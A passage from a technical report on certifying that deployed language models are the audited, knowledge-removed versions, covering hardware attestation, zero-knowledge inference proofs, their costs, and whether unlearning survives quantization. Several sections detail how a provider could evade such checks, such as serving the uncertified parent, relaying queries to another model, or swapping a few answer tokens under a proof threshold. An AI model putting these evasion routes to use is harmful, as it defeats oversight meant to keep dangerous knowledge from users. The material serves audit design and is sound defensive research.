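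This check is still needed when the weights are encrypted. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which a separate service releases the key only to an approved, measured program, so the weights can be read only inside that program. This protects the developer against theft, but it doesn't by itself stop the approved program from loading a different model that needs no key.

### Tying the audit to the answer

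The Attestable Audits design by Schnabl and colleagues checks the weights at the end of a longer chain that begins with the audit. Each stage runs in its own enclave.

The optional first stage produces a compressed copy of the model, which is useful when the original is too large for the audit enclave. The developer checks the enclave's report, encrypts the original model M with a key that only the enclave can recover, and uploads it. The enclave quantizes M into a smaller model, M_q, hashes both, and publishes a signed record linking the two hashes. It then returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form. Whether an audit's findings about M_q also apply to M is a separate question.

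During the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The test runs in a sandbox, a walled-off area inside the enclave, so that hostile code from either party can't interfere with the signing. Only one overall result, R, leaves the enclave, in the signed record that goes to the public log.

This secrecy would be especially helpful in testing for removed knowledge, because the developer could not train the model on the auditor's questions or write a filter for them, as a provider can with the published WMDP questions. The auditor could also reuse the questions on a later version.

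The third stage serves the model to users. A new enclave downloads the records of the earlier stages from the public log and includes them in its own report. The developer loads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the digest is not the expected one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives the answer x with a signature that covers

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R.

If a certified model gave a user dangerous instructions, the user could show this signed record to a regulator, and the provider could not plausibly deny that the model had produced them. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. After an accident, its operator could prove in court which audited model had been driving.

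### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 1.84 tokens per second on four processor cores, so an answer of 300 tokens would take nearly three minutes. The price was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A 16-bit version on an ordinary rented GPU produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times corresponds to processor cores without an enclave, which cost $2.61.)

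Very little of the slowness comes from the isolation, since the same number of cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second. The enclave roughly doubled the price because it required renting a larger machine, and the rest of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU.

Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced throughput by 2.88 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it reduced throughput by 15.38 per cent. They consider the first figure more relevant to providers, who serve many users together and charge by the token.

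An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, but larger models often need several. GPU enclaves did not support this in 2025, according to Schnabl and colleagues, but they do now. In 2026 Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on four and on eight protected B200 GPUs. After they tuned the software, the performance losses were about 1.5 and 3 per cent respectively. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the newer B300 and found losses of 13 to 27 per cent in most of their serving tests with default settings.

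| Test | Hardware and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | one H100, Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9 per cent |
| Cai and colleagues | one H100, Llama 3 8B, one request | 15.4 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 1.5 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 3 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39 per cent |
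| Yin and Wang | one B300, Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 21 per cent |
| Yin and Wang | one B300, Qwen3.6-27B, one setting changed | 9 per cent |

Calculations run at almost full speed under protection. The delays come from moving commands and data between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, because the hardware encrypts this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the processor sent the GPU a piece of work. One popular serving program did this about 185 times per generation step, adding 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the work into fewer, larger pieces removes most of the delay.

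Yin and Wang traced their losses to a related problem. Serving software normally saves time by copying data while the GPU calculates, but under protection the copies wait in a queue. Turning off this overlap raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which is still 9 per cent below the unprotected service's best speed of 4,522. They put the remaining loss at about 1 per cent, but that comparison is fair only if the unprotected service also gives up the overlap, which would slow it down.

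Both 2026 papers come from companies that work on protected computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, and most of Yin and Wang's figures are from single runs. The overhead is also higher for short answers. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 14 per cent when answers were 256 tokens long, and they did not measure the time that attestation or start-up takes. Even so, the results suggest that a provider with recent GPUs and well-tuned software could absorb the overhead, so the 48-fold figure from the 2025 prototype is no longer a good argument against attested inference.

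### What commercial services attest to

Cohere's encrypted service, Model Vault Encrypted, is still in beta. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the service's measurements, none of which is a digest of the model's weights. On AMD machines, separate registers cover the boot software, the disk layout, the rules for which programs may run, the kernel's start-up settings and the operating system image. The start-up settings include a root hash for the system disk, the same kind of hash Tinfoil uses for weights. The list also includes measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver.

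Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* nevertheless states that any change to the vault image, model or configuration changes the measurements. If so, the measurements cover the weights in some way, and a customer could tell that something had changed. But the customer would not know which measurement reflects the weights, or how to compare it with a digest in an auditor's certificate. Cohere could fix this by publishing the weights' digest and explaining how the measured software enforces it. Each answer already comes with an attestation certificate that customers can keep, so the service has most of what a removal certificate would need.

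Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for iPhones and other Apple devices to process themselves. In the 2024 announcement, as quoted on ComputerBase, Apple says that a device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log, and that the attestation includes all code on the server. This is a strong guarantee about the code, and Apple's devices enforce it without users needing to know about attestation. However, it gives an outsider no digest of the model's weights to compare with a certificate.

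Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* in 2026 that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud instead of Apple's own hardware. NVIDIA says that its protected Blackwell GPUs serve Apple's models there. According to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only releases that Apple has approved. Like Cohere, Apple both runs the service and decides which versions count as correct.

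Of these services, Tinfoil's gives the clearest evidence about weights. The enclave report that a customer checks covers the root of the model's disk image. Tinfoil wrote that it had not seen another inference provider offer as strong a guarantee. Tinfoil mostly has to convince customers that it is running someone else's open model unchanged, which may explain why it went further than companies whose main promise is privacy.

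### Who still has to be trusted

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the companies that make the chips. If a manufacturer signed a false report or lost control of its signing keys, any software could pass as the approved software. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists Intel's attestation service and the software's build system among the things a customer must trust. Some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can't inspect it for flaws, though attestation can show that it is genuine and which version is running.

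Attestation is weakest when the model provider also makes the hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation system. A company that designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and serves its own models could come close to having that control.

One remedy is to require evidence from more than one manufacturer. InfoQ (2026) reports that for Apple's workloads on Google Cloud, attestation of any software that could leak user data requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not defeat it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several kinds of enclave, so that each user can rely on the manufacturer they trust. However, a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose the model's weights and the auditor's questions.

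Physical attacks have broken some TEEs, and Cohere says its service does not eliminate the risk of attacks that need deep physical access. Such attacks are a bigger problem for a removal certificate than for a privacy service. A privacy customer may be satisfied if the provider's staff can't easily read prompts, but a certificate is supposed to hold even if the provider wants to cheat, and the provider often has the machines in its own building. Regulators who rely on attestation may therefore also want to know where the machines are and who can open them. Apple has taken a step in this direction by keeping an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its system.

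Manufacturers fix many flaws with new firmware. A report shows which version a machine has, so clients can refuse to use a machine with outdated firmware. Cohere treats outdated firmware on Intel machines as a warning, because some known flaws may not matter for a given customer. An auditor could write a stricter rule into the certificate.

Trusted hardware leaves a further gap when a model needs several GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check each B300 GPU and confirm that the connections between them are working, but can't verify the host software that sets up those connections or the routing tables that decide where the data goes. Yin and Wang recommend that providers disclose this gap until manufacturers find a way to attest to the software and routing tables.

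### Answers from outside the enclave

A valid report is evidence about the answers that an enclave produces, not about the provider's other traffic. Cohere's customers, for example, choose between a Standard and an Encrypted vault, and Cohere's *Model Vault* says that only the encrypted kind supports attestation. A provider that offers both kinds of service could run the certified model in enclaves for customers who ask for proof and the uncertified parent everywhere else.

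This hardly matters to a company that wants assurance about the model it is paying for, because its software can refuse any answer that comes without a valid report. But removing dangerous knowledge is meant to keep it from people who want it, and they would use a service that offers no proof. A regulator would need to require every copy of the model to run in an enclave, and have some way to find copies that don't. The hardware can't help find them, since a machine produces no report if it never starts an enclave.

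If the measured program in an enclave can contact other machines, it could also send a chemistry question to a different model and return the answer under its own signature. The enclave's report would still be accurate, because the approved program did what its code allows. An auditor therefore has to read more of the program than its check on the weights, and the certificate should state which outside services, if any, the program can reach.

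Encryption makes it harder for the provider to watch for misuse. Cohere says it cannot read its customers' prompts or answers, so any filter for dangerous requests would have to run inside the enclave as part of the measured software. An auditor could then see from the report which filter was running, and every update to the filter would change the measurements.

None of this is possible unless the provider agrees. Cai and colleagues call adoption by providers the main barrier. Ristea and Mavroudis add that commercial-scale attestation needs a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI, although Cohere, Tinfoil and Apple have each built one for their own services. So far, most commercial demand comes from customers with confidential data, who care about which software can read their prompts. They have much less reason to ask for a digest of the weights, and providers may not add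 one until a regulator or a large buyer insists.

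## What can cryptographic proofs show while the weights stay secret?

A provider can prove that one fixed set of secret weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. To check the proof, the user needs the question, the answer and a short public value that commits the provider to those weights. The proof does not show that an auditor tested those weights, so the auditor has to establish this separately. Proofs for models with billions of parameters can also take minutes per answer, and the faster systems check only a sample of the calculation.

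### Committing to secret weights

A commitment scheme turns a secret message m and a random number ρ into a public value:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires the commitment to be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about the message m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different messages that open the same com. To open a commitment, its owner reveals m and ρ, and anyone can then recompute com and check that it matches.

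An ordinary file digest is binding but doesn't fully hide the file. Someone who suspected that a company's secret model was an unaltered open release could hash the open release and compare the digests. A commitment prevents this because the outsider doesn't know its random value ρ.

### The statement behind the proof

Let A be the model's architecture, including its rule for choosing tokens. Let x be the prompt and y the answer. Everyone can see com, A, x and y. The provider proves this statement:

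There are weights W and a random number ρ such that com = Commit(W; ρ) and A(W, x) = y.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider do this while keeping W and ρ private. An honest provider can always produce a valid proof, a provider without suitable weights almost surely can't, and the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

A proof only that there are weights that open the commitment com and give the answer y is too weak. A commitment is usually far shorter than the weights, so many other possible sets of weights would open it, even though nobody can find one, and some of them might well give y. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore requires the provider to prove that it knows such weights, not just that they exist. Because the commitment is binding, a provider who knows one W that opens com can't find a second, so every proved answer has to come from the same weights.

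The statement being proved doesn't mention a test or any removed knowledge, and the provider chooses the weights W. A provider can therefore commit to the unedited parent of a certified model and validly prove that every answer came from the committed weights. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment fixes a set of weights but not the product name attached to it, so someone other than the provider has to check the model's identity. Song cites a more extreme case, the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns, and the proofs are still valid because the answers come from those weights.

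A proof shows that an answer was computed with the committed weights. If the auditor has also checked that the commitment opens to the checkpoint they tested, the proof links the answer to the audited weights; without that check, it does not.

### An audit that makes the connection

An auditor with access to the weights could proceed as follows:

1. The developer picks ρ at random and sends com = Commit(W; ρ) to the auditor before seeing any test questions.
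2. The developer gives the auditor W and ρ under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor recomputes the commitment and checks that it equals com.
3. The auditor draws new questions about the removed subject and runs them on that copy of W.
4. If the model passes, the auditor signs a certificate that contains com, the architecture, the tests and the score.
5. When the model is in service, the provider attaches a proof to each answer. The user's software checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the com in the certificate.

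Some developers won't show their weights even to an auditor. The auditor can instead send the questions, and the developer can run them and prove in zero knowledge that the model committed to in com got the reported score. The auditor never sees W, but because the commitment is binding, the later proofs must use the same model that passed the test. The developer sees the questions, so each audit needs new ones. An audit inside a hardware enclave doesn't have this drawback.

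Luck and colleagues found that some published certification schemes guarantee a model's behaviour only on the audit data. Their stronger definition covers the whole distribution D from which the questions are drawn. A model that has the required property on D should pass, and a model that clearly lacks it should fail, except with a small probability that the auditor can calculate. This definition requires questions that are independent of the model and its training data, so the auditor draws them from D only after the developer has committed to the model, and cannot use WMDP's published questions.

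Luck and colleagues work out the case of a model's error rate, and the same mathematics applies to a score on hazardous questions. Let t be the highest acceptable score and δ a margin. The auditor asks n questions and accepts the model if its measured score is at most t + δ. A model whose true score on D is at most t then passes, and a model that passes has a true score of at most t + 2δ. Each of these conclusions fails with probability at most

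2e^(−2nδ²).

Suppose t is 27 per cent on four-option questions, just above chance. With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, the auditor accepts a measured score of up to 29 per cent and can certify that the true score is at most 31 per cent, with less than one chance in 1,000 of being wrong. With 1,600 questions, the same confidence requires a margin of five points, and the auditor can certify only that the true score is at most 37 per cent. Writing thousands of new questions about weapons for every audit would be slow and somewhat hazardous. The guarantee covers only questions like those in D, so a multiple-choice audit gives no guarantee about open-ended requests.

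### Why a forward pass is expensive to prove

A forward pass, one run of the calculation that turns text into predictions, consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Take a product Y = WX, where W holds weights and X holds the previous layer's outputs. Someone who has all three matrices can check the product without repeating the multiplication by picking a random row vector r and comparing rY with (rW)X. For n × n matrices, the multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check about 3n². If the numbers belong to a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a large prime p, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/p.

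*Seal, Then Sample* notes that an auditor who has only a commitment can't calculate rW. The provider has to supply such values and prove cryptographically that they match the committed weights, which takes most of the proving time when there are billions of weights. When the paper's prototype proved answers from a 1.1-billion-parameter model, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. A provider can reduce the time per request by proving several users' requests together. The prototype proved 12 requests together in 181.9 seconds, 6.5 times faster than proving them separately.

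Proof systems also replace each elementary step of a program with an equation, and each step then requires heavy cryptographic computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, needs over 100 million multiplications per pass, according to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026). Some of a model's operations, such as the exponentials in its attention layers, have no simple equation. *NanoZK* replaces them with tables of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that each result appears in the table.

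Floating-point numbers are harder still. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) describes translating them into equations as the main barrier to using short proofs for numerical work. Most systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the converted version's computations. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the converted model and the floating-point original agreed on the most likely next token at about 85 per cent of 334,705 positions. An earlier conversion produced nonsense because it kept too few bits for the values passed between layers.

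A removal certificate would have to cover the converted model, and the provider would have to serve that version. If the provider served the original, some answers would differ from the converted model's, and the provider couldn't prove those answers.

### Proving every step

zkLLM, a system from 2024, made full proofs possible for fairly large language models. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes each. In the comparison by Anchuri and colleagues, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof was only 183 kilobytes long, and checking it took 2.36 seconds. A user could easily afford to check such proofs, but few would wait more than six minutes for each one.

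Wang's NanoZK splits the proof by layer. The provider publishes a Merkle root over all the weights, and each layer's proof shows that the layer used weights covered by that root. Each proof also includes commitments to the layer's input and output. One layer's output commitment must equal the next layer's input commitment, so the provider can't combine proofs from unrelated calculations. Several machines can prove different layers at once, and the proofs for 12 layers total about 83 kilobytes.

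NanoZK's measurements come from very small models. Proving a complete layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor at a width of 128, where width is the number of values representing each token. At a width of 256, the proof needed more than the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. GPT-2 has a width of 768, and Wang projects about 14 minutes for its 12 layers on a graphics processor. Song reports 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 with zkGPT, which Qu, Sun and colleagues built to detect providers who secretly use smaller models (*zkGPT*).

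FlashProve, an earlier project by a different team, is the most efficient full-proof system that Song knows of. Proving a 400-billion-parameter model with it takes about 72 times the computing time that a commercial-style service spends reading the prompt. But it proves a whole-number version of the model, and the architecture has to be public.

Commercial proofs have begun to appear. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examines the 2026 launch of Attestable, which offers proofs for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The announcement omitted the proving time, the name of the proof system and any analysis of how hard it would be to produce a false proof. An auditor would need all three before relying on such a proof in a certificate.

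### Proving a sample

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the cost by checking a few random paths through the model. The provider records the activation of every neuron (a single unit of the network) and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output neuron j and asks for its activation aⱼ, along with the activations aᵢ of all the neurons that feed into it. The verifier then checks that

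aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. Next the verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the user's prompt. Checking isolated neurons works less well, because two models' activations tend to diverge only in the later layers, and a random check might land in an early one.

This reduces the proving time to milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some secrecy is lost, since the verifier sees the weights and activations along each path. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the committed model. In the experiments, the test always caught models that behaved very differently. But a certified model and its parent may differ mainly on the removed subject, so these results give little assurance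 that the test would tell them apart.

The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* builds on DeepProve, a system for proving complete runs of a language model (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026, *DeepProve*). The prototype divides the calculation into chunks and commits to all the values that pass between them before selecting which chunks to prove. For Llama-2-70B it proved five of 163 chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. If a single chunk between the first and last were wrong, one audit would catch it with probability 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of catching it would require 160 independent audits of the same fault.

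The provider must not be able to influence which chunks are sampled. If the software derives the sample from the commitments alone, a provider can alter a commitment and try again until the sample misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. To prevent this, someone else has to supply a random number after the provider has committed. The prototype is also not designed to hide information about the weights, so a provider with a secret model could not use it without further work.

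### Proofs about the weights actually served

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, doesn't convert the model to whole numbers. It proves calculations that the service has already done in ordinary floating-point arithmetic:

1. The provider commits to the deployed weights, their number format, the hidden instructions, the token-sampling rule and its secret key, and a list of permitted rounding errors. The result is a short public value called model_id.
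2. The model answers as usual, while extra software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. The provider commits to this record and the answer. A random challenge then selects blocks of calculation and generated tokens to check.
4. For each selected block, the provider proves that the committed weights, applied to the recorded input, give the recorded output to within the permitted error. For each selected token, it proves that the sampling rule allows that choice.

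The permitted error depends on the hardware's number format and on how it adds up long sums. If vᵢ is a number the service recorded and v̂ᵢ is the result of the exact calculation, the basic test is

|v̂ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ,

where the proof calculates the limit rᵢ from the committed list. Each check starts from the recorded input of its own block, so errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

In Song's tests, all 392,928 blocks from honest runs of two small models passed. When a simulated cheat used weights compressed to 4 bits, every compressed block failed, typically with errors hundreds of times the limit. One common default setting in PyTorch, the software that ran the models, also caused errors of up to 39 times the limit, so an honest provider would have to change that setting to prove its answers. Song found that this and one other change to the arithmetic reduced speed by 1.2 to 2.7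 per cent.

An auditor would need the weights and the secret random values to recompute model_id before putting it in a certificate. Committing to a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 94 seconds, so this step is practical. Because model_id also covers the hidden instructions, it changes whenever the provider edits them, and the auditor would then have to confirm that the part for the weights had not changed.

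The spot checks come from three pools: the calculation for the input, the calculation for the output, and the choice of tokens. If at least half of a pool is wrong, k random checks all miss the fault with probability at most (1/2)^k. Song uses 51 checks per pool, 153 in total, when an outsider supplies the random challenge. Even if a provider could make 2³⁰ attempts, about a billion, the chance that one of them succeeded would be at most

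2³⁰ × 2⁻⁵¹ = 2⁻²¹,

or about one in two million. When the provider's own software derives the challenge, Song allows for far more attempts and uses 315 checks.

Proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B with 153 checks took 450 GPU-seconds. The whole process took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the response. Song therefore suggests committing to every response but proving only a random 1 per cent, which would roughly double the total amount of computation. Tests on larger models have been only partial. A 4-billion-parameter model took 160 seconds with six checks, and the test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component and revealed some of the weights. Song has proved mathematically that the older, slower version of the system reveals nothing about the weights, but has not yet proved this for the version that took 450 GPU-seconds.

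| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | every step |
| Sampled paths, Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | milliseconds | about 3.4 MB | – | random paths, with some weights revealed |
| NanoZK, Wang | one layer of width 128 | 94 s | about 7 kB | about 1.8 s | every step |
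| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion parameters | 1,259 s | 4.3 MB | 46.3 s | 5 of 163 chunks, with no guarantee of secrecy |
| FlashProve-Next, Song | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 s | 8 MB | 10.8 s | 153 spot checks |

The researchers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

### What a threshold of one half lets pass

FlashProve-Next guarantees only that less than half of each pool was wrong. Song acknowledges that, in every response, a provider could therefore skip just under half of the calculation in a pool or replace just under half of the generated tokens. The threshold suits Song's main concern, providers who want to save money. Sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly all the calculation wrong, which is well above the threshold. Mixing two models within a response could stay below it, but requires keeping both loaded and saves less.

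For dangerous knowledge, a few tokens can matter more than the rest of the response. The token pool includes the model's hidden reasoning, which can be much longer than the visible answer. One of Song's test responses had 116 tokens of reasoning and 10 tokens of answer. A provider who replaced the whole answer would have changed only about 8 per cent of the pool, far below the share of changed tokens that the guarantee covers.

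The spot checks might still catch this, because every selected item must pass. If a share d of the pool is wrong, k checks all miss it with probability (1 − d)^k. With 51 checks, the replaced ten-token answer would go undetected about 1.5 per cent of the time, and three replaced tokens in a pool of 300 about 60 per cent of the time.

Serving the parent instead of the certified model could also fall below the threshold. If the removal changed the weights in only a few layers, the parent's calculations in the other layers would match the certified weights. A very small change to the weights might also stay within the permitted rounding error. Song tested substitution by a different model, compressed weights and deliberately altered weights, but not an unlearned model against its parent. A provider can choose a stricter threshold, but lowering it to one tenth would raise the number of checks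 from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6.

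## Does removal survive quantization and changes of number format?

Removal usually survives when a developer rounds a model's weights to 8 bits, but it can fail at 4 bits, depending on how the developer made the edit. Even saving a model in the ordinary 16-bit release format can undo part of an edit. This affects both hosted and open models, because developers typically train in one number format, release in another, and offer smaller versions for cheaper hardware.

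### Rounding to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the simplest version. For a block of weights w and N bits per weight,

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

The step, Δ, is the distance between neighbouring permitted values. Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.08 to 0.08. With 4 bits the step is 0.08/8 = 0.01. If unlearning raises a weight from 0.0123 to 0.0133, both values round to 0.01 and the edit is lost. If it raises a weight from 0.0145 to 0.0155, the rounded value changes from 0.01 to 0.02. When weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, an edit of 0.001 changes the rounded value of only about one in ten. With 8 bits the step is 0.08/128 = 0.000625, which is smaller than the edit, so the rounded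 value of every edited weight changes.

At 4 bits, only one weight in ten changes, and it changes by ten times the intended amount. The average change is therefore about right, but the other nine in ten weights don't change.

Real unlearning edits are often far smaller than this because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step) of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found that unlearning changed the weights of a version of Llama 2 7B by an average of 0.00003 and left 83 per cent of them unchanged. After rounding to 4 bits, with one grid for each tensor, 99.94 per cent of the edited model's weights matched those in the original.

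In the same comparison at 8 bits, 99.0 per cent of the weights matched, even though removal usually holds at that precision. The share of matching weights is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a model retains. Practical quantization software also uses finer grids than this comparison did, because it often sets a separate step size for each small block of weights.

### The first experiments

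Zhang and colleagues found the problem using MUSE, a benchmark for removing BBC news articles from one 7-billion-parameter model and the Harry Potter novels from another. They tested gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, and negative preference optimization, which treats that text as answers to avoid. They ran each method alone and with each of two constraints that protect other knowledge, for a total of six combinations.

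Without a constraint, both methods damaged the models so badly that they scored zero on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. With a constraint, the edited models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization.

One of the tests gives a model the start of a passage from the novels and measures how closely its continuation overlaps with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

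| Model | Before quantization | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Edited by gradient ascent with a constraint | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

The retrained model shows that rounding doesn't create knowledge of the novels, so the edited model's weights must still have held most of the text, even though the test before quantization could not extract it.

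The edited model scored 12.4 at 8 bits, so the removal held. GPTQ and AWQ, more elaborate 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did. RMU is the unlearning method published with WMDP, and quantization raised the RMU model's score on the novels from 14.2 to 50.5. But quantization also raised its score on related material it was supposed to keep from zero to 41.8, so in that case it partly repaired a broken model and restored the forbidden text in the process.

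The measured size of the failure depends on which score is used as the baseline. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, put the knowledge retained on the news articles at 13 per cent before 4-bit quantization and 54 per cent after it. The second figure is much lower than 83 per cent, although their table has the same scores as Zhang and colleagues' for these methods. At 4 bits the four constrained methods averaged 31.5 on the continuation test, which is 54 per cent of the original model's score before quantization (58.4) but 92 per cent of its score at 4 bits (34.2). A regulator can use the lower percentage to judge how much of the original ability someone could get back, and the higher one to see that very little of the edit survived.

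### Why the text comes back, and attempts to stop it

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the original and edited weights round to nearly the same values, so the two quantized models are nearly the same model. Wang and colleagues add a second cause. They treat quantization as a small disturbance ε to the edited weights W and approximate its effect on the unlearning loss L, the quantity that training minimizes:

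L(W + ε) ≈ L(W) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the slope of the loss at W and H is its curvature. They found that forgetting sits in a narrow, steep-sided basin, while ordinary knowledge sits in a wide, shallow one. A disturbance that barely affects the model's other abilities can therefore push it out of the region where it forgets. Both causes could operate at once, but they suggest different remedies.

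Zhang and colleagues tried to make the edit large enough to survive quantization by using a higher learning rate, but only on the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With gradient ascent on the novels, the continuation score then barely changed, from 16.6 before 4-bit quantization to 16.4 after. The larger edits did more damage to the models' other abilities, and one model's score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to zero.

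If small changes to the weights can undo the removal, the developer can try to make it more robust. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, and edit only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, this lowered one of the 4-bit model's scores from 33.8 to 22.2, close to the 18.5 of a 4-bit model that was never trained on the articles.

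Mishra and Mehreen's QUAIL is less convincing. It adds a penalty whenever the edited model's outputs on the unwanted text are too close to the original's. If zₖ and zₖ′ are the original and edited models' scores for token k, out of K possible tokens, the penalty is

(1/K) Σₖ max(0, ½ − |zₖ′ − zₖ|).

Mishra and Mehreen report that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on the news articles don't support that. Without the penalty, the 4-bit model scored 24.4 on the continuation test. With it, the model scored between 24.2 and 37.0 across ten settings, and the unedited model scored 36.2. One likely reason is that the penalty acts on outputs, not weights. Many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output even when each is too small to survive rounding.

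### Edits that hold at 4 bits

The best evidence that removal can survive quantization comes from *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests the removal of hazardous knowledge. The method finds the layers that contribute most to recalling facts, then edits one matrix in each of four such layers to move the model's internal values for the unwanted subject away from where they were. In three edited models tested on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, neither 8-bit nor 4-bit quantization brought the knowledge back.

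*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), also concentrates the edit. It trains small adapters at a high learning rate and merges them into the main weights before quantization. Its most surprising results come from the ordinary methods it uses for comparison. Gradient ascent with the same kind of constraint that failed for Zhang and colleagues reduced the continuation score on the novels to zero, and the score was still zero after quantization to 4 bits.

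| Method | Test | Original | Edited | Edited, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Zhang and colleagues | Harry Potter text | 99.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, Abitante and colleagues | Harry Potter text | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KUDA, Fang and colleagues | Harry Potter text | 99.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| KUDA, Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | 63.8 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| KUDA, Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP biology | 59.6 | 29.2 | 25.5 |
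| KUDA, Qwen3-8B | WMDP biology | 74.2 | 28.4 | 26.7 |

The first two rows show opposite results for the same method and the same kind of constraint. The two teams used different base models for the novels and tuned the constraint separately, and either difference could explain the results. An auditor therefore can't tell from an unlearning method's name whether its edits will survive.

In KUDA's 4-bit tests, quantization lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 60.6 to 52.9, so part of its fall in biology may be general damage. Fang and colleagues didn't report 4-bit scores for the unedited models, which would have shown whether it was. Still, the quantized model scored 25.5 per cent in biology, almost exactly chance, and it would have scored well above that if it had recovered its biology knowledge.

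Two other methods give similar results. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 or 8 bits raised the probability of correct WMDP biology answers by at most 0.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports almost no recovery of the Harry Potter text at 4 bits. On the news articles, however, the continuation score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for questions about them rose by 9.4 points. Removal by the same method can therefore survive quantization on one subject and partly fail on another.

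### When saving the file undoes the edit

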